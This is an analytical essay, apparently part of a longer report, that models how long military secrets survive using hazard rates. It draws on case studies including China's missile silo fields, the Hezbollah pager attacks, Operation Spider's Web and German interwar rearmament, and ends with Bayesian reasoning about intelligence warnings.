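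Other experienced people disagreed about how long secrets last. *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook by the classification specialist Arvin Quist, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, collects some of their opinions. Hanson Baldwin, a military journalist, wrote in 1946 that history showed no military secret could last long. Two years later, Vannevar Bush replied that this "flies in the face of the facts", and cited American work on detecting submarines, which had stayed secret to great advantage in the Second World War. John Foster, a former head of Pentagon research, said in 1974 that there could be "no magic formula" for the number of years. Quist adds that some nuclear data had been classified for over 40 years, whereas some conventional weapons technology goes out of date in about five. The nuclear example is weak evidence for Bush's view, because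 information can remain classified long after an adversary has learned it.

According to FAS, the US defence secretary told officials in October 1970 to consider the "probability of compromise" when deciding how long to keep information classified. A hazard rate is one way to calculate that probability.

### The survival formula

A hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that an owner loses a secret that is still intact. Suppose that the rate is 0.22 a year, or about 1.8% a month. To last five years, the secret has to get through sixty months in a row, each with a chance of about 98.2%. Multiplying that chance by itself sixty times gives about 33%. With ever shorter intervals, the calculation becomes a simple formula for the chance S(t) that the secret is still intact after t years:

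S(t) = exp(−λt)

Here exp(−λt) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λt. The median lifetime is the time when S(t) reaches one half, and it equals ln 2/λ, or about 0.69 divided by the rate. The mean lifetime, 1/λ, is longer than the median because a few secrets last a very long time.

The formula helps explain the task force's two figures. If secrets last five years on average, the rate is 0.2 a year. Only 37% of secrets then last five years, so lasting that long is indeed unlikely, and 18% get out in the first year, which is a large risk for anything vital. If instead half of all secrets get out within a year, the rate is 0.69 a year.

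A secret usually has several ways of getting out, and it survives only if it survives all of them. If the routes are independent, the chances of surviving each one multiply, which means that the rates add:

λ = λ(leaks) + λ(foreign collection) + λ(independent discovery)

Leaks are careless or deliberate disclosures by insiders. Foreign collection covers the adversary's spies, satellites and intercepts, and independent discovery is the work of its scientists. An insider whom the adversary has recruited could count as either a leak or foreign collection, but should be counted only once.

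Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly rates are 0.02 for leaks, 0.15 for foreign collection and 0.05 for independent discovery. The total is 0.22, so the secret has a median life of 3.2 years and a 33% chance of lasting five. Foreign collection accounts for about two-thirds of the losses. Stopping every leak would raise the five-year chance only to 37%, while halving the rate of foreign collection would raise it to 48%.

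All three rates must refer to the same event. A leak that reveals only that a programme exists belongs in an estimate of the time to detection, and counting it in an estimate of the time to identification would make that estimate too short. Comparing the total with past cases is also useful. The starting figure of six or seven years to identification corresponds to a rate of 0.10 to 0.12 a year, and the four years for concealed nuclear plants to 0.17, so the total used in the illustration is somewhat more pessimistic than either.

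| Total yearly rate | Median lifetime | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.9 years | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.10 | 6.9 years | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.22 | 3.2 years | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.37 | 1.9 years | 69% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.69 | 1.0 year | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Equal chance of 0.05 or 0.69 | 2.9 years | 73% | 41% | 30% |

Few programmes face the same risk every year. Quist quotes a British procurement specialist who observed that military equipment becomes less sensitive as events occur, usually at unpredictable times, rather than in proportion to time. The analyst can account for this by adding up the rates for each year. For example, a programme that spends three years in a laboratory at a rate of 0.05 a year and then two years in field tests at 0.4 a year has a total of 0.95, so its chance of staying secret for all five years is exp(−0.95), or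 39%.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

The last row of the table describes an analyst who thinks a secret is equally likely to be durable, with a rate of 0.05, or fragile, with a rate of 0.69. A durable secret has a 78% chance of lasting five years and a fragile one 3%, so the analyst should average these chances, which gives about 41%. Averaging the rates instead gives 0.37, which implies a 16% chance of lasting five years. Using the average rate understates the chance of a long surprise, and the error grows with time. At ten years the correct answer is 30%, but the average rate gives 2%.

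The same analyst should also take the secret's age into account. Imagine 1,000 secrets, half of them durable and half fragile. After five years, about 389 durable ones and 16 fragile ones remain. A secret that has lasted five years therefore has a 96% chance of being durable, and its expected rate has fallen from 0.37 to about 0.075 a year. The average risk is lower because most of the fragile secrets are gone, not because any individual secret has become safer.

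Baldwin and Bush could therefore both have been right, if they had different secrets in mind. This also makes a single best estimate of the rate a poor basis for planning. An analyst who is unsure whether the rate is low or high should calculate the survival chance for each and average the results, weighted by how likely each rate is.

### A rate for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure how often people give secrets away in order to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that every person in on a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, and that one leak is enough to end the secrecy. Among N people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N times p when the result is small. He used this chance as the group's hazard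 rate.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. The third was misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest value of p consistent with that assumption.

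| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people a year | Rate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 | 0.12 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 | 0.03 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 | 0.12 |

At the lowest of these rates, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, and about 1,250 could keep one for ten. At the FBI rate, the limits would be about 42 people for five years and 21 for ten.

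As the last column of the table shows, PRISM and the FBI scandal have the same whole-group rate because both lasted six years. The sixtyfold difference per person comes entirely from dividing that rate by 30,000 for PRISM and by 500 for the FBI scandal. The 30,000 is the NSA's total staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. Grimes acknowledges this and explains that he chose high headcounts to get a cautious minimum for p.

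His figures are therefore easy to misuse. If 500 people understand a secret weapon, the PRISM rate gives a chance of exposure of about 0.002 a year and a median lifetime of about 340 years. With the FBI rate, the median is about six years. The first answer is absurd because it applies a rate per employee to a count of people who understand the secret. Counting security clearances creates the same problem, since a project may have thousands of cleared staff who each know a fragment and only a few dozen who could explain the whole. An analyst has to count people in the same way when estimating the rate and when applying it.

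A central objection in Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) is that Grimes counted too many people. Hagen thinks a faked moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth, whereas Grimes counted all 411,000 who worked for NASA at its peak. He also objects that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, and that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, published their work in medical journals. Hagen also reports the philosopher Dentith's argument that none of the three whistleblowers had been part of the conspiracy he exposed, although Hagen accepts that they were at least insiders at the institutions concerned.

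Hagen's strongest point is probably that one leak is often not enough to expose a secret. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, described the company's cooperation with the NSA in 2006, and two NSA employees also came forward before Snowden. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded.

Leaving out secrets that never emerged makes p too high, while counting people who knew nothing makes it too low. More importantly for military secrets, Grimes measured the time to public disclosure, which can come years after an adversary discovers the secret. The whole-group rates of 0.03 to 0.12 a year are more useful than the rates per person because they don't depend on the headcount, but they come from only three scandals.

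Grimes's original formula worked only for a constant number of conspirators, as he acknowledged in *Correction* (Grimes 2016). When the number fell, the formula multiplied the current, lower rate by the whole time elapsed, so the calculated chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the years passed. The corrected version adds up the rate over time, as in the laboratory example above. It still uses a probability as a rate, so the rate can never exceed one a year, and even a conspiracy of millions would take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. This hardly matters for groups of a few thousand.

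Quist estimated the chance of a leak from the government's perspective in FAS's *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to his handbook. He put the chance that a cleared person is a spy at about 1 in 100,000, based on the number of Americans publicly known to have passed secrets to foreign governments. He multiplied that figure by the number of people who know a secret to get the risk of deliberate betrayal. He thought carelessness was 10 to 100 times more common than betrayal, though many careless remarks never reach an adversary. To estimate how many do, he multiplied several more factors, including how often people communicate, how well classification officers check what those people write, and how likely a recipient is to pass the information on.

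Quist warns that his constants may be wrong by a factor of ten. His figure for spies is based only on known ones. It is also a chance per person, not tied to any time period, so it cannot be used directly as a yearly rate in the formula. His reasoning about conversations may be more useful. The number of possible conversations within a project grows with the square of the number of people, so doubling the staff can roughly quadruple the chances for an outsider to overhear something. He suspected that talk between colleagues in insecure places was a major source of leaks.

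The illustration's figure of 0.02 for leaks would fit a secret known to about 5,000 people at Grimes's lowest rate, or 80 at his highest. It seems more honest to use a wide range, perhaps 0.01 to 0.1, than any one number.

### A rate for independent discovery

Software offers better data on how often two parties find the same thing. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw for which no public fix exists, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Governments and criminals keep such flaws secret so they can break into computers. The secret loses most of its value when someone else finds the flaw and the software's maker repairs it.

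*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of more than 200 software exploits from 2002 to 2016. Over half of the flaws behind them were still publicly unknown. The study estimated that the exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaws were first discovered. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical stockpile, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws within a year.

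Ablon and Bogart's data on exploits can be used to test how well a constant rate fits real secrets. The average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a rate of 0.145 a year. At that rate, the formula predicts that a quarter of the exploits would be gone after 2.0 years and a quarter would last beyond 9.6, which is close to what Ablon and Bogart report. Some of the agreement may arise because they estimated life expectancy with an exponential model, fitted to 127 exploits, which itself assumes a constant rate. Slightly more exploits were lost early than the formula predicts, as one would expect if some flaws were more fragile than others. But Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted a long or short life. The Intercept (2017) notes that severe flaws did not disappear faster than minor ones, nor did flaws in widely used programs.

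The 5.7% corresponds to a rate of about 0.06 a year, less than half of the total. At least some of the remaining losses had nothing to do with discovery, since The Intercept reports that software upgrades made some exploits obsolete. Similarly, an adversary that replaces its radars for unrelated reasons may make a secret weapon obsolete without knowing about it. An estimate of how long a capability can still surprise an adversary may therefore need an additional rate for obsolescence.

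Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection is small and may be unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public. A government needs to know how often a rival service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. The public figure could be too high, because it includes discoveries by anyone, while the government may care about only one adversary. It could also be too low, because it omits flaws the rival found and kept secret.

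The illustrative 0.05 for independent discovery is close to the RAND figure, but thousands of skilled people can look for a flaw in common software with an ordinary computer. Far fewer can search for a new way of enriching uranium, so 0.05 may be too high for that kind of secret. The rate could be much higher than 0.05 in a field where several countries are pursuing the same goal. The most relevant evidence is probably how far behind the adversary's own researchers are.

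### A rate for foreign collection

Foreign collection has the largest rate in the illustration, 0.15, but the weakest data. The rate is a judgment, loosely in line with the past cases. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a related question: how easily states could hide nuclear weapons programmes over the next ten years.

In this calculation, concealment technology has a score that starts at 20 and rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120 as AI models, 3D printing and similar tools improve. Detection starts at 50 and rises in jumps, by 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven, because governments have tended to improve monitoring only after a crisis. The gap between the two scores determines the chance that monitors detect a covert programme. That chance is close to 100% at the start, about 50% when the scores are equal, and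 never below 10%.

Allison and Herzog then assume that states worldwide begin covert programmes at a combined rate of 0.05 a year. One justification they give is that about ten states have the necessary knowledge and each might have a 0.5% chance of trying in a given year. They multiply the rate of attempts by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over ten years to get R, the expected number of undetected attempts. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − exp(−R).

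| How fast concealment tools double | Chance of an undetected attempt in ten years | With large early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 33% | 32% |

In another version, states become more willing to try once concealment is far ahead of detection. The chance in the fastest case then rises to 76%, or to 59% with the investment in detection.

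Allison and Herzog describe the index behind the model as a heuristic, not a means of prediction. That caution is justified, because nobody can measure the scores and the result depends heavily on when one overtakes the other. In the slowest case that happens after a little over six years, and almost all of the 16% comes from around that point and later. The results are also sensitive to how much a lead in concealment encourages states to try. Anyone reusing the model should check the equations, since the first printed formula for the chance of detection reverses the sign of the gap. The later version matches Allison and Herzog's description.

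The model's 0.05 is the rate at which states attempt covert programmes, not the rate at which those programmes are discovered, so it can't serve as the hazard rate for a secret. The model also assumes that monitors have only one chance to detect each attempt, whereas a real programme runs for years and can be discovered in any of them. A 10% annual chance of detection becomes a 65% chance over ten years, so the model probably overstates how many long programmes would stay hidden.

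An adversary's intelligence collection improves in jumps. A new satellite or a well-placed agent can suddenly raise the rate of discovery, and better concealment can lower it. For a secret meant to last ten years, it makes sense to use separate rates for the early and late years and to calculate at least one case in which the adversary's collection improves sharply.

### Linked routes and undetected losses

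The formula adds the rates because it assumes that the routes are independent. Grimes makes the same assumption about individual leaks. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes exposure as a "memoryless" process, in which past events do not affect the present risk. Intelligence rarely works that way. In Cuba and at al-Kibar, early hints showed analysts where to look.

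A hint that reveals little by itself can therefore make a secret much less likely to survive. Suppose an adversary's rate of finding a programme unaided is 0.05 a year, hints reach it at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the first hint raises its rate of finding the programme to 0.5 a year. The hints reduce the chance that the secret lasts five years from 78% to 45%. An analyst who ignored them because none gave the secret away would badly overestimate how long it would last. Links between routes can also make the estimate too short, for example when the same defector is counted under both leaks and foreign collection, which makes the total rate of discovery too high.

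The earlier calculation, in which a five-year-old secret had a 96% chance of being durable, assumes that the owner would know if the secret had been lost. Often the owner would not know, because an adversary that has learned a secret has good reason to hide the fact. Suppose the mixture of durable and fragile secrets is still equal, but the owner notices only half of all losses. After five years without any sign of a loss, a secret has a 63% chance of being durable and only a 58% chance of still being intact. If the owner never notices losses, the lack of any sign provides no evidence, and the chance that the secret is intact is the original 41%.

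The German navy kept trusting Enigma without positive evidence that the Allies had not broken it. The owner of a secret needs positive evidence of what the adversary still does not know, such as the questions about heavy water that Germany sent to an FBI-controlled radio station in 1945.

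## Step three: adjusting for what technical and open sources can see

An analyst can improve on the illustrative rate of 0.15 a year for foreign collection by listing the programme's signatures and identifying those the adversary could detect.

Lenfestey, Rowan and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Secrecy and Surprise in a Ubiquitous ISR Environment*, propose a list of this kind for the US armed forces' own operations. (ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.) They would record how large each signature is, how long it lasts and where in the spectrum it appears, and then work out the weakest sensor that could detect it. The same method works for a weapons programme. A hole six metres wide that stays open for a month will escape a satellite that can't detect anything smaller than ten metres. It may also escape a sharper satellite that passes only every two months.

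The table compares typical signatures of a field of missile silos with those of a secret software exploit.

| Stage | Missile silo field | Software exploit | Collection with the best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Design institutes, engineers' papers | A few people with ordinary computers | Open sources, human sources |
| Testing | Trial silos, missile flights | Runs on the owner's own machines | Imagery, signals and physical measurement for silos; human sources for the exploit |
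| Production | Factories, large orders for steel and concrete | Copying a file | Imagery and purchase records for silos; almost nothing for the exploit |
| Training | Crews and loading drills at a range | Practice on a private network | Imagery and signals for silos; human sources for the exploit |
| Deployment | Hundreds of holes, roads and trenches that stay put for decades | Brief traffic on the target's network | Imagery for silos; the target's own network monitoring for the exploit |

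With the silo field, and with the data centres where developers train AI models, there is something large to photograph at almost every stage. With the exploit there is almost nothing, so better satellites would not have shortened the lives of the exploits that RAND studied.

A new tactic resembles the exploit, because the adversary may already know every piece of equipment involved. The only things left to discover are the idea, perhaps a few rehearsals, and the people who know about them. Agents and intercepts are much more likely than cameras to find these.

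### How independent analysts found the Chinese silo fields

For decades China kept about 20 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*. In the summer of 2021, researchers found three fields in the northern deserts where China was building many more silos. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 320 new silos in those fields.

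The Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* recounts that in September 2019 Hans Kristensen described new silos at a training ground in Jilantai, Inner Mongolia. The Federation's *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* follows one of these silos through satellite images. Crews began preparing the ground in July 2019, had dug a six-metre hole inside a wider pit by early August, and put a shelter over it in September. The shelter protected the work from frost and sandstorms and also hid the hole.

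Work on the missile silos near Yumen, in Gansu province, began in March 2020, but most of it took place after February 2021. Decker Eveleth was then in his last year of college, according to the notes to Eveleth and Panda's podcast *Why the Experts Missed China's Nuclear Expansion* (2026). He had already helped to map China's missile brigades. Jeffrey Lewis and Eveleth explain in *Chinese ICBM Silos* (2021) that Eveleth recognised the Jilantai type of shelter in pictures from Planet, whose satellites photographed the area almost daily at three-metre resolution. The search took weeks, according to the Washington Post's report of 30 June, carried by the Anchorage Daily News as *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). Lewis said in a Middlebury article that the two had suspected such silos might exist but had not expected so many.

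Size helps explain the success. At a resolution of three metres, a six-metre hole is only two pixels across, but the most common shelter at Yumen covers about 4,100 square metres, or roughly 460 pixels, so covering the holes made them easier to find. Sharper satellites could have shown the holes themselves, but each of their pictures covers only about 78 square kilometres, and the field extends over more than 1,000.

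Once researchers knew the pattern, they found the other fields quickly. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists spotted one near Hami, in Xinjiang, and the group disclosed it on 26 July, less than five months after work began. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* reports that a US Air Force research institute publicised another, at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, on 12 August. The institute's analyst had used free pictures from a European satellite mission, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*.

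At first the pictures did not prove that the structures were silos, and some people suggested they were windmills (Kristensen and Korda 2021). This was plausible, since some man-made objects in radar images of the area turned out to be wind turbines, according to SpaceNews. By that autumn, crews had taken down more than 40 shelters across the sites, and the pictures showed what looked like silo hatches and access roads wide enough for missile trucks.

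The strength of the new force was much harder to judge, because a silo can be empty. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that Soviet planners would not know which ones to attack. China studied that scheme and reportedly chose to dig shallow decoy silos instead. Lewis strongly suspected a similar shell game at Yumen, while Eveleth took no position. Both thought the silos were probably for the DF-41, then China's newest ICBM, but the Pentagon now says the missiles belong to the older DF-31 family.

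In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, about a third of them (Liang 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*). Korda (2026, *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*) could not confirm this from commercial images and suggested the claim might rest on human sources or intercepts. Six months later Kristensen and colleagues had checked images from several companies and still saw no widespread loading.

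How much the lack of pictures means depends on how China loads its missiles. If each of 100 loadings had an independent 3% chance of appearing in a picture, the chance of missing them all would be about 5%, so the lack of pictures would be evidence against the Pentagon's claim. If crews did all the work at night or under cover, the lack of pictures would mean very little.

It was no easier to see whether the silos were ready for use. By early 2024 American intelligence had concluded that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. That spring, commercial images showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. Kristensen and colleagues connect the covers with repairs, but they could make that connection only because the intelligence had become public.

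Yumen stayed hidden from the public for about 15 months, but the US government may have known sooner. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along" (Associated Press, 2021). The command offered little evidence, so 15 months is best treated as an upper limit. In either case, the fields provided little surprise, because construction was still going on at all three in 2026, giving the United States about five years' notice before they were fully usable.

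### The argument that openness is ending surprise

*The Challenge of Military Surprise in an Open World*, a commentary from the Washington research organisation CSIS, refers to a "death of secrecy" in military affairs. Satellites and drones watch bases and construction, civilians post videos of troop movements, and hackers and whistleblowers supply documents. Lenfestey and colleagues warned in 2018 that American forces might lose secrecy and surprise altogether. They note that by 2015 commercial imaging satellites made up 14% of working satellites, compared with 8% for military surveillance satellites.

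The argument is strongest when it rests on archives and on the number of people searching. Companies photograph places that no customer has asked about and keep the pictures, so a secret has to be hidden from every future search as well as today's. Lewis and Eveleth first thought that work at Yumen had begun after February 2021, but older images showed that it had started almost a year earlier. Lenfestey and colleagues add that the US government can hardly stop an adversary from obtaining a picture once it is in a company's archive.

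Searching has also become so easy that many people can try unusual ideas, and only one has to succeed. The owner can't easily foresee which harmless-looking trace will match something in someone else's records. On this view, the rate of foreign collection rises every year until secrecy is no longer worth the effort for anything that involves many people or much material.

Neither work goes that far. The CSIS commentary ends by calling surprise "far from obsolete" and expects it to come from unconventional methods such as cyberattacks and small raids. Lenfestey and colleagues hope that decoys and smaller, more dispersed forces will restore some of it. Two later operations provide a test. (The attack of 7 October 2023 on Israel would be a poor one, because Israel had collected much of the evidence beforehand.)

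### Exploding pagers and Operation Spider's Web

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded almost simultaneously. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed around 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000.

Press accounts agree on the outline, though they rely heavily on anonymous officials and former Israeli agents. Israeli intelligence started work on the pagers about two years before detonating them. It hid a small amount of explosive in the batteries and sold the devices to Hezbollah through front companies, under the name of a real Taiwanese brand. It sold Hezbollah the rigged radios about nine years before detonating them.

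Very little of this was visible from outside. The assembly took place indoors, the sale looked like ordinary trade, and the devices worked as pagers. Hezbollah reportedly put some of them through airport-style scanners and found nothing. It had wanted pagers because it feared Israel was tracking its members' mobile phones.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* counts four target bases. Ukraine's president said the operation used 117 drones and claimed hits on more than forty aircraft. Kyiv Independent's *'We went to hell and back to achieve this result'* reports 13 to 21 heavy bombers destroyed and others damaged. The technology was familiar, and Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern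 drone warfare* (2025) describes the drones as probably modified commercial models.

Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), put the preparation time at one year, six months and nine days in Babel's *Operation “Spiderʼs Web”. SBU revealed new details*. That fits his remarks to Interfax-Ukraine, which suggest a starting date of 23 November 2023. He also told Interfax-Ukraine that very few people knew of the plan. The SBU set up a haulage company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, rented an office and warehouses, and bought five trucks. The SBU says the hired drivers also carried ordinary freight, which strengthened the company's cover. The drones travelled to the bases under the roofs of small wooden houses.

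CEPA's *Ukraine attack the spiders web still needs humans* cites reports that the trucks passed Russian security controls unnoticed. Maliuk, however, says that the houses came with power packs and solar panels that fell under sanctions, which caused trouble at the border, and that the SBU had to bribe Russian customs officers. If so, Russian officials noticed something irregular but took it for ordinary smuggling. These details all come from the Ukrainian side, which has reasons to make itself look good and to protect its real methods.

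The survival formula shows roughly how much evidence the two operations provide about the rate of discovery. If openness had raised that rate to 2 a year for any preparation of this kind, Spider's Web would have had about a 5% chance of lasting 18 months. At the illustrative rate of 0.15 the chance is 80%, and at 0.05 it is 93%. The operation is therefore strong evidence against a very high rate, but it doesn't show whether the rate is moderate or low. The radios are better evidence on that question, because a secret has a 26% chance of lasting nine years at 0.15 and a 64% chance at 0.05.

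But both operations succeeded, and similar ones that failed early may never have become public, so the true rate could be higher than these cases suggest. The argument about openness seems to apply to silos and other large, fixed structures but not to small items shipped as ordinary goods.

### German rearmament: strength first hidden, then exaggerated

Denial means hiding true signatures, and deception means planting false ones. Between the world wars, Germany used both to mislead Britain and France about its air force.

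The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 banned Germany from having an air force. The Dutch aircraft maker Anthony Fokker moved 120 fighters and 400 engines from Germany to the Netherlands by rail, hiding their outlines under tarpaulins, and left a few airframes behind for Allied inspectors to find. The inspectors made more than 800 visits in six weeks in the autumn of 1924, but people at many of the sites knew they were coming.

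Germany did its most important work where the inspectors could not go. Under secret agreements of 1922, the army discharged pilots on paper and they trained at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. At home, a commercial flying school and the airline Lufthansa provided cover for others. The inspectors left in January 1927. They concluded in their final report that Germany had never intended to disarm, but they had no single decisive proof, and London and Paris did not act.

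In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and falsely claimed that it was stronger than Britain's. To support the claim, the government flew transport aircraft painted to look like new bombers in mass displays, alongside fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. It also showed off a hand-built Do-17 bomber that could outrun several foreign fighters, though the production version was considerably slower. The American aviator Charles Lindbergh toured German factories and told Allied officials that military action against Germany would be foolhardy. British estimates of German air strength had been too low for years, but within months they became too high.

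Germany continued to hide other parts of its rearmament. Its published military budget for 1936 was about 340 million reichsmarks, while the secret one exceeded three billion. It first presented the He 111 bomber as an airliner, with a smoking lounge where the bomb bay would go.

In both periods, the British relied heavily on what Germany let them see. Denial mainly delays detection, while deception can lead an adversary that knows a programme exists to badly misjudge its strength. Analysts should therefore give the most weight to signatures that are hard to fake. A display flight takes some fuel and paint, whereas trained crews and working factories take years to develop. Silos are harder to classify, because even an empty one is expensive to dig, though presumably far cheaper than one with a missile inside.

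Deception requires staff and leaves traces of its own. Germany needed one office to obstruct the inspectors and, from 1934, another to coordinate rearmament. It also needed clerks to keep several sets of accounts. Any of them could have talked, so a large deception lowers the rate of foreign collection but raises the rate of leaks. Simple decoys need fewer people but may not last as long. American forces attacked plywood missile sites during the Kosovo war, and Lenfestey and colleagues observe that good intelligence work can eventually expose such dummies.

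### Moving the rate up or down

The adjustment applies only to the rate for foreign collection. For each stage of the programme, the analyst takes the most exposed signature and asks:

- Could the adversary's sensors or sources register it?
- Do they regularly cover the place or the people concerned?
- Do the adversary's analysts have a known example to compare it with?

| Answers | Change to the rate | Result, starting from 0.15 | Median time if collection were the only risk |
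|---|---|---|---|
| All yes | Multiply by 3 | 0.45 a year | 1.5 years |
| Mixed | None | 0.15 a year | 4.6 years |
| All no | Divide by 3 | 0.05 a year | 13.9 years |

The factor of three is a judgment. It fits Yumen fairly well, since 1.5 years is close to the 15 months the public took to learn of the field, but the secret at Hami lasted less than five months. It makes sense to try factors of two and five as well, and to average the resulting survival chances.

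One easily observed stage can do more to expose a programme than several hidden ones, as field tests did in the earlier example of a programme that began in a laboratory. An owner who can move the tests indoors or replace them with simulation protects the secret better than one who tightens security at the laboratory.

If the owner has reason to exaggerate or build decoys, the higher rate should apply only to detection. The rate for identifying the capability's strength should stay the same or fall.

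Some mistakes in applying the rule are easy to recognise:

- The analyst raised the rate because satellites can see the site, and then used it to predict when the adversary will know the capability's strength. Five years of pictures have not settled how many Chinese silos hold missiles.
- The rate is low because nobody has reported a signature, although nobody has looked. Pictures of the work at Yumen existed for more than a year before Eveleth searched them.
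- Camouflage has lowered the rate, with no allowance for how conspicuous the camouflage is.
- The list of signatures covers the weapon but omits purchases, freight and paperwork. Spider's Web ran into trouble over solar panels.
- The rate moved sharply after a spectacular success or failure elsewhere, although nothing about this programme or its adversary had changed.

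## Step four: why surprise can outlast detection

The rates worked out so far give the time until the adversary's analysts detect the capability. This step adds the time its leaders take to accept that finding. In the cases below, that took from about ten days to more than a year.

Cynthia Grabo spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), she treats it as an axiom that a warning is useless while it stays in the analyst's mind. The decision-maker must receive it, recognise it as a warning, and have enough trust in the people giving it to act. She distinguishes strategic warning, which comes early enough for countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when the attacking forces are already moving. A government that has missed the strategic warning may ignore or misread the tactical one.

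### Whether better collection helps

Most research on this delay concerns surprise attacks, because they leave inquiries and archives behind. It started with Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which distinguished signals, the clues to the real danger, from noise, the mass of other clues that point elsewhere or mean nothing. Several American agencies held clues to the attack in 1941, but some got lost among signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed them. In the foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials watched a few familiar dangers instead of the likely ones.

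The political scientist Richard Betts put more of the blame on leaders. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that they often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, so a failure of intelligence can't be separated from a failure of policy. He doubted that reorganisation would cure this, because appointing a devil's advocate or always assuming the worst creates new problems, and leaders have little time for either. His later book *Surprise Attack* applies the argument to Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, and finds that the victims had unmistakable warnings but missed chances to react.

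Michael Handel, an Israeli-born scholar of strategy, was at least as pessimistic. In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977), he saw no direct link between how much information a state has and its ability to prevent surprise. He wanted armies to plan on having no warning at all.

Grabo agrees that poor analysis has caused more failures than poor collection, and that a crisis can bring analysts more reports than they have time to check. A large amount of confirming evidence can even make them suspicious, because they expect an enemy planning a surprise to be less obvious. But she rejects the idea that failure is inevitable, and thinks better training and closer contact between analysts and leaders would help.

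In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, disagrees most directly with the earlier writers. He compared failures with successes and concluded that the difference was precise, tactical-level intelligence combined with leaders who were willing to listen, not imagination or better analysis. On his account, better collection does help, as long as it produces details that someone can act on.

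Handel and Dahl disagree less than it first appears, because Handel uses "more information" to mean greater volume, while Dahl uses it to mean greater precision. A simple calculation shows why volume and precision have such different effects.

### The belief problem in numbers

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

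The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the threat is real than if it isn't. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 2% chance, or odds of 2 to 98, that a rival has a certain weapon. An analyst then reports an indicator that is five times as likely if the rival has the weapon as if it doesn't. The odds become 10 to 98, or about 9%. A second, independent indicator of the same strength raises them to 50 to 98, or about 34%.

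Deception works by making the indicator common when there is no threat. If troops mass on a border before half of all attacks but in only 10% of quiet periods, the ratio is five. If the rival then holds exercises until troops mass in 25% of quiet periods, the ratio falls to two. The indicator now raises the minister's estimate from 2% to just 4%, even though every report of the troops is true.

| Belief before the evidence | One weakened indicator (ratio 2) | One indicator (ratio 5) | Two independent indicators (ratio 5 each) | One precise report (ratio 100) |
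|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 34% | 67% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 74% | 92% |

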